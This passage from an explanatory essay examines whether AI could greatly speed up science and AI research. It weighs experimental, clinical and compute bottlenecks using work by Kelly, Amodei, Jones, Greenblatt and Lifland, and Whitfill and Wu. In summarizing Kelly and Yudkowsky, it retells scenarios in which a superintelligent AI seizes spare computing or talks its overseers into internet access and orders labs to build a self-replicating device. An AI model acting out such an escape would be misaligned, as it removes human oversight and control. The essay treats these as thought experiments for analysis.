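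This works only as well as the coordinator's list of approaches. In Anthropic's experiment, the researchers supplied the starting directions. When they had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, the pool was heavily skewed towards self-training, and extra rounds of checking and debate only partly corrected this. A company might therefore still need people, or models trained in very different ways, to suggest directions for the agents.

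Central control also covers only one company's agents. Rival AI companies keep their results secret, so their agents may repeat one another's work, as competing laboratories do. Within a company, one wrong decision by the coordinator could make every agent abandon a good approach at once. By contrast, Marshall and Warren could keep studying bacteria in the stomach because they didn't need permission from the rest of their field.

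## Experiments in the physical world

A company can assign a thousand agents to a thousand ideas in seconds, but in most sciences someone must then test those ideas on real materials or living things. Cells grow, patients age and telescopes collect light at the same rate no matter who is doing the research. These delays are the strongest argument for using science as a model of superhuman AI research. They put an experimental limit on the pace of research, which better thinking alone can't raise. People disagree about how high that limit is.

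### Thinkism

The writer Kevin Kelly made the argument in *Thinkism*, a 2008 essay on his website, The Technium. He was responding to a scenario in which an AI smarter than any human appears and takes over the internet's spare computing power. Within hours it works out how to design artificial proteins and emails orders to several laboratories. Two days later the proteins arrive by courier and assemble themselves into a tiny device that can build more advanced ones. Kelly wrote that "not much" would really happen the day after such an AI appeared.

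He called the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism". He argued that nobody could discover how cells age by reading and thinking about everything in print, because much of the necessary data does not exist yet. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. A simulated cell could run faster than a real one, but researchers would still have to check the simulation against real cells, which would develop at their normal speed.

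Parts of this are too strong. Swanson found the link between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome entirely by reading, although it took a trial with patients to support it. Computers can also now predict the shapes of proteins, which once required laboratory work for each protein. Demis Hassabis, who shared a Nobel Prize for one such system, AlphaFold, described it as "a billion years of PhD time done in one year" (quoted in Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*). But AlphaFold could replace new experiments only because it learned from the many protein structures that people had determined in laboratories over decades.

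Kelly himself expected AI to speed up discovery, perhaps significantly. His argument is a good reason to doubt that AI will transform science overnight, but he didn't estimate how much faster science could go over ten years.

### A speed limit set by society

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor extend the argument from nature to society by comparing self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and other games by playing against itself. In both cases, a better system produces better data, which improves the system further. This process took a few hours for AlphaZero but more than two decades for the cars, because mistakes on the road are dangerous and developers could expand each round of testing only so far.

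Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays wherever new knowledge depends on experiments with people or organisations, from drug testing to economic policy. They think the burden such experiments place on society puts "hard limits" on how fast anyone can learn. In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they add that an AI could not remove these limits by improving its own design, because the limits lie outside the AI.

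Some of these limits are choices, though. Narayanan and Kapoor write that societies probably won't, and shouldn't, allow a rapid expansion of such experiments, but a government that cared more about speed could permit more tests, or riskier ones.

In a debate with Narayanan published as *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra raised a different objection, that an AI might learn general skills from games, programming and simulations, where data is plentiful, then apply them to messier tasks with little further practice. Narayanan agreed that this would count against the speed limit, as would truly convincing simulations. He would also change his mind if a small team built an agent that could reliably do a task such as shopping, even if it was too slow and expensive to sell. Since then, AI has made great progress in mathematics and programming, but mistakes in those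 fields usually have minor consequences, so we can learn little from this progress about tasks where mistakes have serious ones.

### The fixed-share calculation

A simple calculation shows how much an experimental limit matters. Suppose a project takes ten years, of which experiments take one and thinking takes nine. If an AI thinks infinitely fast but the experiments take as long as before, the project still takes a year, so it finishes at most ten times sooner. In general:

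speed-up = 1 / (e + (1 − e) / k)

Here e is the share of the original time that experiments take, and k is how many times faster everything else becomes.

| Share of time spent on experiments | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Thinking infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 1% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

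If experiments take up a tenth of research time, thinking 100 times faster gives almost all the possible speed-up, and thinking even faster adds less than 10%. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies this calculation to different fields. He guesses that thinking and routine mathematical labour make up about 90% of the bottleneck in pure mathematics, which would allow a tenfold speed-up.

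The calculation assumes that thinking and experiments never overlap. In practice, a biologist may read and plan while her cells grow, and speeding up that reading would not bring the result any sooner. The real ceiling could therefore be lower than the one in the table. Duraisamy points out that the shares themselves could change as AI becomes more capable, which could raise the ceiling.

### Fewer, parallel and faster experiments

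The ceiling holds only if an AI needs the same experiments as people do, in the same order and at the same speed. Suppose the year of experiments in the example consists of twelve month-long experiments, and thinking now takes no time. The table adds three improvements, one after another.

| Improvement | Time for experiments | Speed-up of the whole project |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 10 times |
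| Better planning makes eight experiments unnecessary | 4 months | 30 times |
| The other four run in two batches of two | 2 months | 60 times |
| A new instrument halves the length of each | 1 month | 120 times |

The four experiments need two batches because two of them depend on the results of the others. The project's serial depth, the number of steps that must happen one after another, is therefore two, and no number of laboratories could reduce it. A better thinker might predict the first batch's results well enough to skip it, but if the prediction was wrong, the second batch might be wasted.

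There is some evidence that machines can choose experiments better than people. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2016 study in which a machine-learning model that had learned from chemists' unpublished failed attempts outperformed experienced chemists at choosing conditions for making new vanadium compounds. One contributor to Works in Progress imagines asking AI systems for the fewest experiments that would teach us how to prevent illness and death, though nobody knows how few that would be.

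Simulations can replace some experiments, but not always reliably. Bisht and colleagues give the example of new battery materials. A quantum-mechanical calculation takes hours and gives only an indirect sign of whether a material will be stable. Making the material can take months, and researchers must then interpret the result before it counts as evidence. An AI that proposes candidates much faster than laboratories can make them creates a backlog. It has an advantage only if its candidates are better or if it can identify which ones to leave out.

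Yudkowsky observed that many laboratories close at night, which suggests that people limit laboratory output more than equipment does. If equipment were the bottleneck, laboratories would probably run it around the clock. A laboratory that is open 40 hours a week could increase its output by a factor of 4.2 by staying open for all 168 hours.

The gain would be smaller for experiments that already run unattended, such as growing a culture for a week. Yudkowsky also answered his own observation by suggesting that progress may depend on new instruments and how long they take to develop. If so, using the old instruments all night would help much less.

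Automated laboratories can remove the part of the delay caused by staff. An early example is Adam, a robot that a group from Aberystwyth and Cambridge described in 2009. It formed hypotheses about yeast genes and tested them with its own equipment. Such a robot can run day and night and prepare many samples at once, but the yeast still has to grow. According to Bisht and colleagues, only a minority of the systems now called AI scientists control any laboratory hardware.

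Laboratories may also have to change before they benefit much from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that electric motors brought factories little benefit for nearly forty years after the first central power station. The gains came when owners redesigned whole factories around production lines. Most laboratories are designed for human hands and working hours, so an AI directing experiments in them may achieve less than it would in a laboratory built for robots. Building new laboratories would take time, but each one could serve many projects.

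### How much a little data can reveal

Yudkowsky has also argued that people make very poor use of the data they have. His story *That Alien Message* (2008) takes place in a world where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night, stars begin to brighten and dim in a pattern, one per second. The pattern stops after about six weeks, having delivered about four million bits (binary digits). Ten years later, a second message begins.

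People work out that each message is a picture, like one frame of a film, showing a world with three dimensions of one kind and two of another. The second frame reveals motion, and the third how the motion changes. The fifth frame looks almost exactly as they predicted. They eventually realise that their own world is a simulation, and that the beings who run it think far more slowly than they do. They persuade these beings to give them internet access, then ask laboratories by email to make the parts of a tiny machine, much as in the scenario that Kelly mocked. All this takes three days for the beings outside and half a billion years for the people inside.

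Yudkowsky concluded that even Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently. He wrote that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though it might still prefer Newton's theory. Such feats have a theoretical limit, because one bit of data can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining possibilities. Even within this limit, the answers to twenty perfectly chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to pick one possibility out of a million.

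In 2023, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published the main objection, that observations must suit the question. Two apples half a metre apart attract each other, but a gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder, so a webcam can't detect the attraction. When Henry Cavendish measured such a force in the eighteenth century, he had to build special equipment, with heavy balls, a sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind.

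A webcam would show the apples falling side by side without moving towards each other. This fits Newton's theory only if one assumes an enormous mass, the Earth, below the picture. The same frames would fit a camera on an accelerating spaceship, or a world where the ground pulls on everything. Extra frames soon stop helping, because the two-thousandth frame of a falling apple adds almost nothing to the earlier ones. The evidence that favoured Einstein over Newton came from precise measurements of Mercury's orbit and of starlight passing the Sun.

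The two sides are partly arguing about different claims. Yudkowsky wrote only that the AI would be considering general relativity, while titotal took him to mean that it would think the theory fairly likely. An AI could well list the right theory among its candidates after seeing very little data. To learn which candidate is true, it needs data from cases where the candidates predict different results, and sometimes only a new instrument can provide such data. Titotal accepts that an AI with the same experimental results as human physicists could have found the laws of physics far sooner.

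Drug testing shows how far real experiments can fall short of the theoretical limit. In the ranked list of possible treatments for Raynaud's syndrome, fish oil came 1,025th. Eleven ideal yes-or-no answers could pick one item out of 1,025, but a failed trial of a single drug removes only that drug and leaves 1,024. An AI could do much better if it understood the disease well enough to rule out whole groups of drugs at once, and efficient use of existing data would help most there.

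A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data* defended Yudkowsky by pointing to Adam and to a machine at Cornell University that derived laws of motion from measurements. The contributor argued that if machines already do simple versions of this task far better than people, a superintelligence is more likely to manage the hard versions. This argument is reasonable but limited. People had set up the moving objects that the Cornell machine studied, so it did not have to isolate the important variables from a casual video.

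The story also depends on experiments. The people inside the simulation learn much of what they need from the outside world's physics papers, and they infer far more from the results than the physicists who obtained them did.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei takes a position between Kelly and Yudkowsky in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, working at 10 to 100 times human speed, and asks what would hold them back. An air force with too few planes gains little from more pilots. In the same way, he argues, we should ask how much a task benefits from additional intelligence when other things are scarce. He calls this benefit the marginal return to intelligence, and lists five things that could limit it:

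- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells, animals and hardware take a certain amount of time to respond, and many experiments must follow one another.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Some systems are chaotic, so even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can.
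- **Constraints from humans.** Laws, habits and the need to avoid harming people slow down many projects.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, for example, and a chip can hold only so many transistors before it becomes unreliable.

Amodei expects most of these limits to matter less over time, and treats only the laws of physics as absolute. An AI that must wait for animal experiments at first might later develop a way to learn the same thing from cells in a dish. It could also design instruments that supply missing data, or help make clinical trials more efficient. In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, one reader thought Amodei was still too cautious and asked how anyone could be confident that there is no way to speed up or avoid most of these bottlenecks.

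Amodei predicts 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. He estimates that more than half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a tool or technique such as CRISPR gene editing. He thinks brilliant researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, for three reasons. The same few people tend to make them repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many could have been made earlier. For example, biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize it could be used to edit genes. And most don't depend on one another, so AI systems could pursue many at once.

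This evidence is suggestive but selective, because it is easy to see in hindsight which neglected idea was valuable, and people forget the many that led nowhere. If new tools drive biology, Yudkowsky's point about the time instruments take also matters more. Amodei calls his essay a set of guesses and says his more detailed predictions don't rest on any rigorous method.

He doubts that AI could make 100 years of progress in a single year, because some experiments would fail and AI systems would have to wait for the next attempt. Yet he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. The two views are consistent if the main limit is serial depth, the number of steps that must happen one after another. More laboratories can increase the number of discoveries made in a decade without reducing the time each one takes.

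Benjamin Jones (2025), the economist who described the burden of knowledge, turned Amodei's idea into a mathematical model in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. He divides research into tasks, some of which machines can do. In his model, "machines" include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI. Progress depends on the work done on every task:

dZ/dt = ζ × Z^φ × [∫ r(j)^θ dj]^(1/θ)

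- Z is the outcome that researchers want to improve, such as how long people with a heart condition live, and dZ/dt is its rate of improvement.
- r(j) is the amount of work done on task j, and the integral adds up all the tasks.
- θ (theta) is a negative number that sets the strength of bottlenecks. The further it is below zero, the more the least-finished task holds back the rest.
- φ (phi) sets whether progress gets easier or harder as Z rises, and ζ (zeta) is a constant.

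A research team with a fixed budget divides its money between machines and people. If machines do a share γ (gamma) of the tasks and become so good that their work costs almost nothing, the team can spend the whole budget on what remains. It follows from Jones's equations that the greatest possible speed-up, compared with machines that are no cheaper than people, is

[1 / (1 − γ)]^(1 − 1/θ)

The table gives this maximum for two strengths of bottleneck.

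| Share of tasks that machines do | Strictest bottleneck (θ = −∞) | Weaker bottleneck (θ = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

The middle column repeats the fixed-share calculation, using money instead of time. Under the weaker bottleneck, plentiful machine work can partly make up for scarce human work. For example, thousands of simulations can reduce the need for laboratory tests. If machines do 90% of the tasks, the ceiling is ten times higher than in the fixed-share calculation, which therefore describes an extreme case. The answer depends heavily on θ, which someone would have to measure for each field.

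Jones's model also gives Amodei's phrase an exact meaning. If machines become 1% more productive at the tasks they do, progress speeds up by 1% times their share of the research budget. Suppose machines do 90% of the tasks and θ is −1. When they are as cost-effective as people, they take 90% of the budget, so progress speeds up by 0.9%. Once they are 100 times as cost-effective, they take 47%, and at 10,000 times they take 8%. Further improvements in AI then speed up progress very little unless they allow machines to take over more tasks.

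The model measures progress per dollar and does not include time spent waiting for experiments. A laboratory can hire more people with the money it saves on AI, but spending more does not make cells divide sooner. For research with long experiments, the ceiling on pace could therefore be much lower than the ceiling on progress per dollar.

### From a database to a patient

AI agents can search existing data quickly, but they still have to wait for physical experiments. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR. That adds up to almost 20,000 hours of work, or about ten years for one person working full time. The search could go this fast because other people had already collected and sequenced the DNA. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*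 (2026) reported in October that the system's function was still unknown. Finding out requires making and testing the enzymes, and Amodei notes that growing bacteria or other cells for an experiment can take days or weeks.

There is also a dispute over who found the system first. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work his team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, but suspected that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic says it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't read them. Whoever is right, the case is better evidence that agents can search quickly than that they can choose what to look for.

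Insilico Medicine used AI to help find rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring. In *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026), the company announced the start of a Phase 3 trial, the large test that normally comes before approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well.

The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) explains why a promising molecule may not become a usable drug. Most drugs that enter human testing fail. Patients differ in age, genes, diet and earlier treatment, and a drug may miss its target, help only a narrow group, cause a dangerous side effect or prove impossible to manufacture reliably.

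Amodei thinks better drugs would shorten trials. Many trials need thousands of patients because the drugs barely work, and a small benefit is hard to distinguish from chance. Doubling a drug's effect cuts the number of patients needed to about a quarter, by a standard rule of thumb in statistics. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months, and Amodei thinks that about two months would have been enough. In a later interview he speculated that AI could shorten clinical trials to one year.

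Ruxandra Teslo, who campaigns for faster trials, replied to that interview in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026). She argues that Amodei confuses a trial's chance of success with its length. Her example is osteoporosis. Researchers can test osteoporosis drugs on rats whose bone loss closely resembles patients', and 84% of Phase 3 trials succeed, compared with 58% across all diseases. Yet these trials typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, last three to five years and cost between $500 million and $1 billion. Only two osteoporosis drugs are now in late-stage development.

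The trials are long because fractures are rare, even among people with weak bones, and researchers must wait for enough fractures to compare the groups. Greater confidence in a drug doesn't change this. Researchers would need fewer fractures to show that a much more effective drug works, so Amodei's argument still has some merit, but fractures in the untreated group would be no more frequent.

A measurement that predicts fractures could shorten the wait. Bone density is an obvious candidate, but Teslo reports that the effort to qualify it for use in trials took twelve years. She blames data scattered across companies, weak funding and a slow regulatory process rather than any gap in the science.

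The same delays could slow improvements in AI drug design. Most AI systems that design drugs learn mainly from data on animals and on cells in dishes, which reflect the human body imperfectly. According to Teslo, systems that could predict trial results with near-certainty would need much more data from people, which only trials can supply. The systems can't learn from this data faster than the trials produce it.

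Small early trials are the easiest part of the loop to speed up, since they can finish fairly quickly and are designed to show how a drug behaves. In Australia, most need only an ethics committee's approval and a notice to the regulator before they start. Industry leaders told Teslo that patients there receive their first doses about twice as soon as in the United States. Similar rules elsewhere would give researchers human data sooner, but a large trial would still have to wait years for fractures to occur.

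## Faster researchers with the same computing power

Experiments in AI research run on computers, so researchers don't have to wait for patients or cells. In a typical experiment, they train a model with some change to its design or data, then measure whether it has improved. This still takes time and computing power, so experiments limit AI research too, but nobody knows how high that limit is.

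Forecasts of an intelligence explosion depend heavily on that limit. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that new chips and data centres take years to build, so a sudden explosion would have to come mainly from better software running on a roughly fixed stock of computers. How much faster would progress be if research labour grew enormously but computing power did not?

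### Serial depth in AI research

Suppose a line of research has twelve steps, and the result of each determines what to try next. Each step takes three weeks of thinking and programming, then one week of computing. One team finishes in 48 weeks. Twelve teams would take nearly as long, but a team that thought and programmed 50 times faster would finish in under 13 weeks, 12 of them spent computing. When so many steps depend on earlier results, extra years of work help more than extra people, and a faster mind can do more years of work in each calendar year.

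*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of a robot factory. No number of engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would need several rounds of finding, installing and testing improvements. In the standard equation for the production of ideas, by contrast, enough extra researchers can produce any pace of progress, as long as λ is above 0.

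Trammell argues that the ceiling depends on tools for dividing research and recombining the results, such as software that coordinates teams of agents. If these tools improve as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the ceiling causes no delay. If they improve more slowly, an explosion takes longer, and if they improve slowly enough, it may never happen.

Training a model also has serial depth, since many calculations depend on earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments at once, but shortening each experiment takes technical advances such as faster chips. The largest training runs can last three months or more, which would feel like twelve years to a researcher who thinks 50 times faster than a person. A company can avoid some waiting by repeatedly improving a model it has already trained, though Chan and colleagues say the limits of this approach are unclear.

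### Three companies with the same total computing power

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (Greenblatt and Lifland, 2025) compares three imaginary companies. Each has a total of 10 million H100-years of computing power (the H100 is a common AI chip). The last two rows of the table can be calculated from the other figures.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
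| Research staff | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Ability of staff | nobody above today's median | similar to a leading AI company | all world-class |
| Total labour | 16 person-years | 4,000 person-years | 10 million person-years |
| Chips in use at once | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp represents a company that has automated its research. Its staff would really be 200,000 copies of an AI that matches the best human researchers and works 50 times as fast, so the fifty years in the analogy would take one calendar year. The company would run 10 million chips for that year. Greenblatt and Lifland ask readers to ignore one side effect of the analogy, which is that fifty years would leave time for a five-year training run.

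They guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieved. The move from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is similar, since AutomatedCorp again has 50 times as much time, as well as more and better staff. They conclude that this move should speed up progress at least tenfold, and their best guess is about 20 times. By the same argument, anyone who expects little from automation should expect SlowCorp to do almost as well as NormalCorp, which few people would find plausible. Chan and colleagues similarly say that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers today, or if they worked a tenth as fast.

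These numbers are intuitions, but they are low relative to the increase in labour. Greenblatt and Lifland allow for crowding by using a λ of about 0.7 for the growth from 800 to 4,000 staff and 0.3 for the growth from 4,000 to 200,000. Each increase then raises the pace about threefold, and multiplying that by 50 for the extra time gives roughly 150 times, before counting the better staff. Guessing 10 or 20 times already assumes that fixed computing power cancels most of the gain.

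They also assume that experiments will need less computing power by then. AutomatedCorp could train a model about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, in a week on 100 chips.

### Why the two moves might differ

Greenblatt and Lifland admit several ways in which losing labour could hurt more than gaining it would help. People need time to get started on a project, so they may get less done in a week than a fiftieth of what they would in a year. Greenblatt and Lifland suggest giving SlowCorp two weeks to compensate. The best few researchers may also matter far more than the rest. SlowCorp loses them, while AutomatedCorp gains more people like those NormalCorp already has.

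The balance between labour and computing power is a more serious problem. A wheat farmer with the right amount of water would lose most of her crop with a hundred times less, but would gain little from a hundred times more. AI companies presumably also try to balance their spending on staff and chips. If so, SlowCorp could be crippled while AutomatedCorp did hardly better than NormalCorp.

Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that this matters much, because the computing power used in AI research grew more than ten-million-fold between 2012 and 2025. They argue that if research needed a narrow balance between computing power and researchers, this growth should have upset it. They also point out that companies can't hire much faster or much better researchers at any price, so today's balance doesn't show how useful such researchers would be.

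They also imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people, whose AI researchers are no better than our median researcher, and who have as much computing power as we do. The aliens might suspect that faster researchers would be of little use to them, but by our standards they would be in SlowCorp's position. Unless we have some reason to think that the benefits run out at human speed, we should not assume that we can judge this better than the aliens can. This is a fair reply to anyone who simply assumes that the benefits run out, but evidence about how labour and computing power combine would override it.

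The comparison may also exaggerate how badly SlowCorp would do, because SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per employee but uses research methods designed for far fewer. A company that had always had so many chips and so few people would have automated much of its experimental work and learned to train models in a day. Such a company would still be slower than NormalCorp, but we have little basis for guessing by how much.

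### Experiments near the size of the largest models

The main objection is that research may be limited by the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, which may not have grown with computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms made it 700 times cheaper by 2026 to train a model to the level of GPT-2, which came out in 2019. Researchers can therefore run far more experiments of that size. But the largest models have also grown, so a company that could afford three full-size experiments in 2019 might still afford only three. In that case, the ten-million-fold growth in computing power was not a test of what happens when labour outgrows the supply of large experiments.

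Large experiments matter because a change that improves a small model may do nothing for a large one, or harm it. Small models may also be too weak to show an effect. If researchers had experimented only on models like GPT-2, they probably could not have learned how to make models reason at length or use tools.

Greenblatt tentatively answers that a company with abundant AI researchers could settle for a smaller model, trained with perhaps 1,000 times less computation, and run many experiments near that size. He estimated that slightly over four years of algorithmic progress would make up for the loss, which would take the company about five months at ten times the normal pace. He also doubts that lessons from small models transfer so badly, since researchers still use many ideas developed on much smaller ones.

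This strategy would fail if the abilities that matter appear only in very large models. But the size of the largest model is partly a company's choice, because the physical limit is on the total amount of computing, which a company can divide into a few large experiments or many smaller ones.

### Whitfill and Wu's two estimates

Economists would describe this dispute in terms of the elasticity of substitution, σ, between thinking and computing power. If σ is above 1, enough thinking can make up for a shortage of computing power. If it is below 1, the shortage sets a ceiling on progress, and near 0, extra thinking is almost useless without extra computing power.

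Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to estimate σ for AI research. They collected 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. They combined labour and computing power as follows:

F = [γ × K^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

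- F is effective research effort, which replaces L in the equation for the production of ideas.
- K is the computing power available for research.
- L is research labour.
- γ (gamma) is the weight of computing power, between 0 and 1.

A company that can easily replace people with chips will buy many more chips per employee when chips get cheaper. In this equation, if wages double relative to the price of computing, a company that minimizes its costs will increase its computing power per employee by a factor of 2^σ. The price of computing fell steeply over the period, and computing power per employee rose sharply. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58. By this estimate, such a doubling raised computing power per employee about sixfold, which means that thinking readily replaces computing power.

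They then replaced K with the number of experiments a company could run at the size of its largest models, and the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0.

The two models lead to different readings of the same history, in which computing took a growing share of the companies' spending and wages a falling share. If the price of computing is the price of a calculation, it was falling, and the companies seem to have switched to the cheaper input. If it is the price of a full-size experiment, it was rising, because AI models grew faster than the price of a calculation fell. Companies that spend a growing share of their money on something as its price rises probably can't do without it.

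It matters a lot which model is right. Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is above 1, AI researchers could cause an explosion on a fixed stock of computers, as long as ideas don't get harder to find too quickly. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as the field advances. But if ideas did get easier to find, a fixed number of human researchers could also cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

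The data are too weak to choose between the models. Whitfill and Wu had no record of how much computing power each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of full-size experiments constant, so the estimate near 0 depends entirely on how staff numbers changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took up 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, nine times as much as the final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not affect σ if the true ratio stayed the same every year, but nobody knows whether it did.

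The higher estimate is also sensitive to how the price of computing is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu calculated it differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly below the dividing line of 1. The estimate for full-size experiments stayed near or below 0 in all their checks. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

### A hundred times the research labour

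The table, calculated from Whitfill and Wu's equation, shows how much a company's effective research effort would increase if it had a hundred times as much research labour but no more computing power for experiments. The calculation assumes that labour and computing power have equal weight.

| σ | A hundred times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35 times | no ceiling |
| 1 | 10 times | no ceiling |
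| 0.83 | 6 times | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| Near 0 | almost no change | almost no change |

If the company can run ten large experiments a month and σ is high, the extra researchers can learn more from small experiments, reanalyse old results and find flaws in a design before anyone tests it. If σ is near 0, they produce a hundred times as many proposals, but the company still tests ten a month and learns no faster. A σ of exactly 0 is hard to believe, because then picking the best ten proposals from thousands would make no difference.

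Even a σ of 0.83, which is not much below 1, puts a firm limit on how much additional researchers can speed up progress. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses this value to show that an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress only about 30 times. That would still be an enormous acceleration, so a limit does not by itself rule out the speeds that Greenblatt and Lifland expect.

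The speedup also depends on the weight given to computing power. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing makes up about two-thirds of research spending. With that weight and a σ of 1, a hundred times the labour would speed up progress 4.6 times instead of 10.

A hundredfold increase may be an underestimate. Chan and colleagues calculate that one leading company's computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, while such companies employ thousands of people. This assumes that AI researchers would need no more computing power than today's systems. Running them would also leave fewer chips for experiments. Greenblatt and Lifland assume that AutomatedCorp would use a fifth of its computing power to run them.

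### Whether past progress depended on growing computing power

Better algorithms cut the computation needed to train a language model to a given level by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023, according to an earlier estimate. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out where this gain came from. They removed improvements from a small model and measured how much more computation it needed. Together, the improvements they tested reduced computation by less than a factor of 10. They estimated from other published work that the remaining improvements reduced it by less than another factor of 10, so the total gain on small models was less than a factor of 100.

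Most of the rest seems to come from improvements that save more computation as models grow. The largest is the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced the older LSTM. The Transformer needed about 8 times less computation than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated a saving of about 77 times at the scale of 2017's leading models. The Transformer and a better rule for dividing computation between model size and training data together account for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. But the largest model they trained had only 29 million parameters, so the figures for large models are uncertain.

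If this is right, much of the apparent progress in algorithms also required bigger computers. Chan and colleagues warn that estimates based on these years may therefore overstate what researchers could achieve with a fixed stock of chips.

However, researchers may be able to discover an improvement without large computers, even if it is only useful on them. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) reports that the Transformer's inventors ran all their published experiments on a single machine with eight chips. Barnett also examined 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models. Researchers could have developed about half of them with no more computation than it took to train GPT-2, or with only eight H100 chips. Nine needed almost no computation, mostly because they were faster ways of getting the same mathematical result.

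Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments and later tests on larger models, so they understate the total computation used. Excluding innovations that needed almost no computation, the amount used per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than computing got cheaper. This might mean that discoveries increasingly need large experiments, or just that researchers used the chips they had.

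Other evidence is also mixed. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) finds that some algorithmic advances improve models even with little computing power. But *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes research suggesting that the improvements that help large models most also take the most computing power to find and test.

Companies may have found improvements suited to large models because they expected their computing power to keep growing. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a company with a fixed supply of chips would have reason to look for methods that work well at a smaller scale, as university laboratories already do. Nobody knows how many such methods exist, because the companies with the most researchers have had little reason to search for them.

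### Experiments that could settle the question

Ho and Whitfill argue that further analysis of past data would add little, and that researchers should run experiments instead. One experiment would give different researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power and compare what they discover. Another would test how well improvements found on small models carry over to large ones. The second would need enough computing power to train one of the largest models, so only a few companies could run it.

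Cunningham and colleagues propose that AI companies randomly vary their teams' labour and computing power. Since this would be expensive, they suggest using AI agents in place of some of the people. The cheapest option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling either alone achieved almost nothing but doubling both helped a lot, σ would be low. Trammell instead proposes giving the same problem to larger and larger groups of agents for a fixed time, to see when adding more stops helping.

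In a 2026 experiment that comes close to this, the evaluation organisation METR tested agents on speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers also compete to train quickly. Each 1% improvement by people cost about $2,500 in labour. The agents found their first improvements cheaply but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run, according to Cunningham and colleagues. The agents' results came from a single run. Experiments on such a small model use little computing power, so the agents more likely ran out of good ideas than out of compute. The result is therefore better evidence about the agents' weaknesses than about σ.

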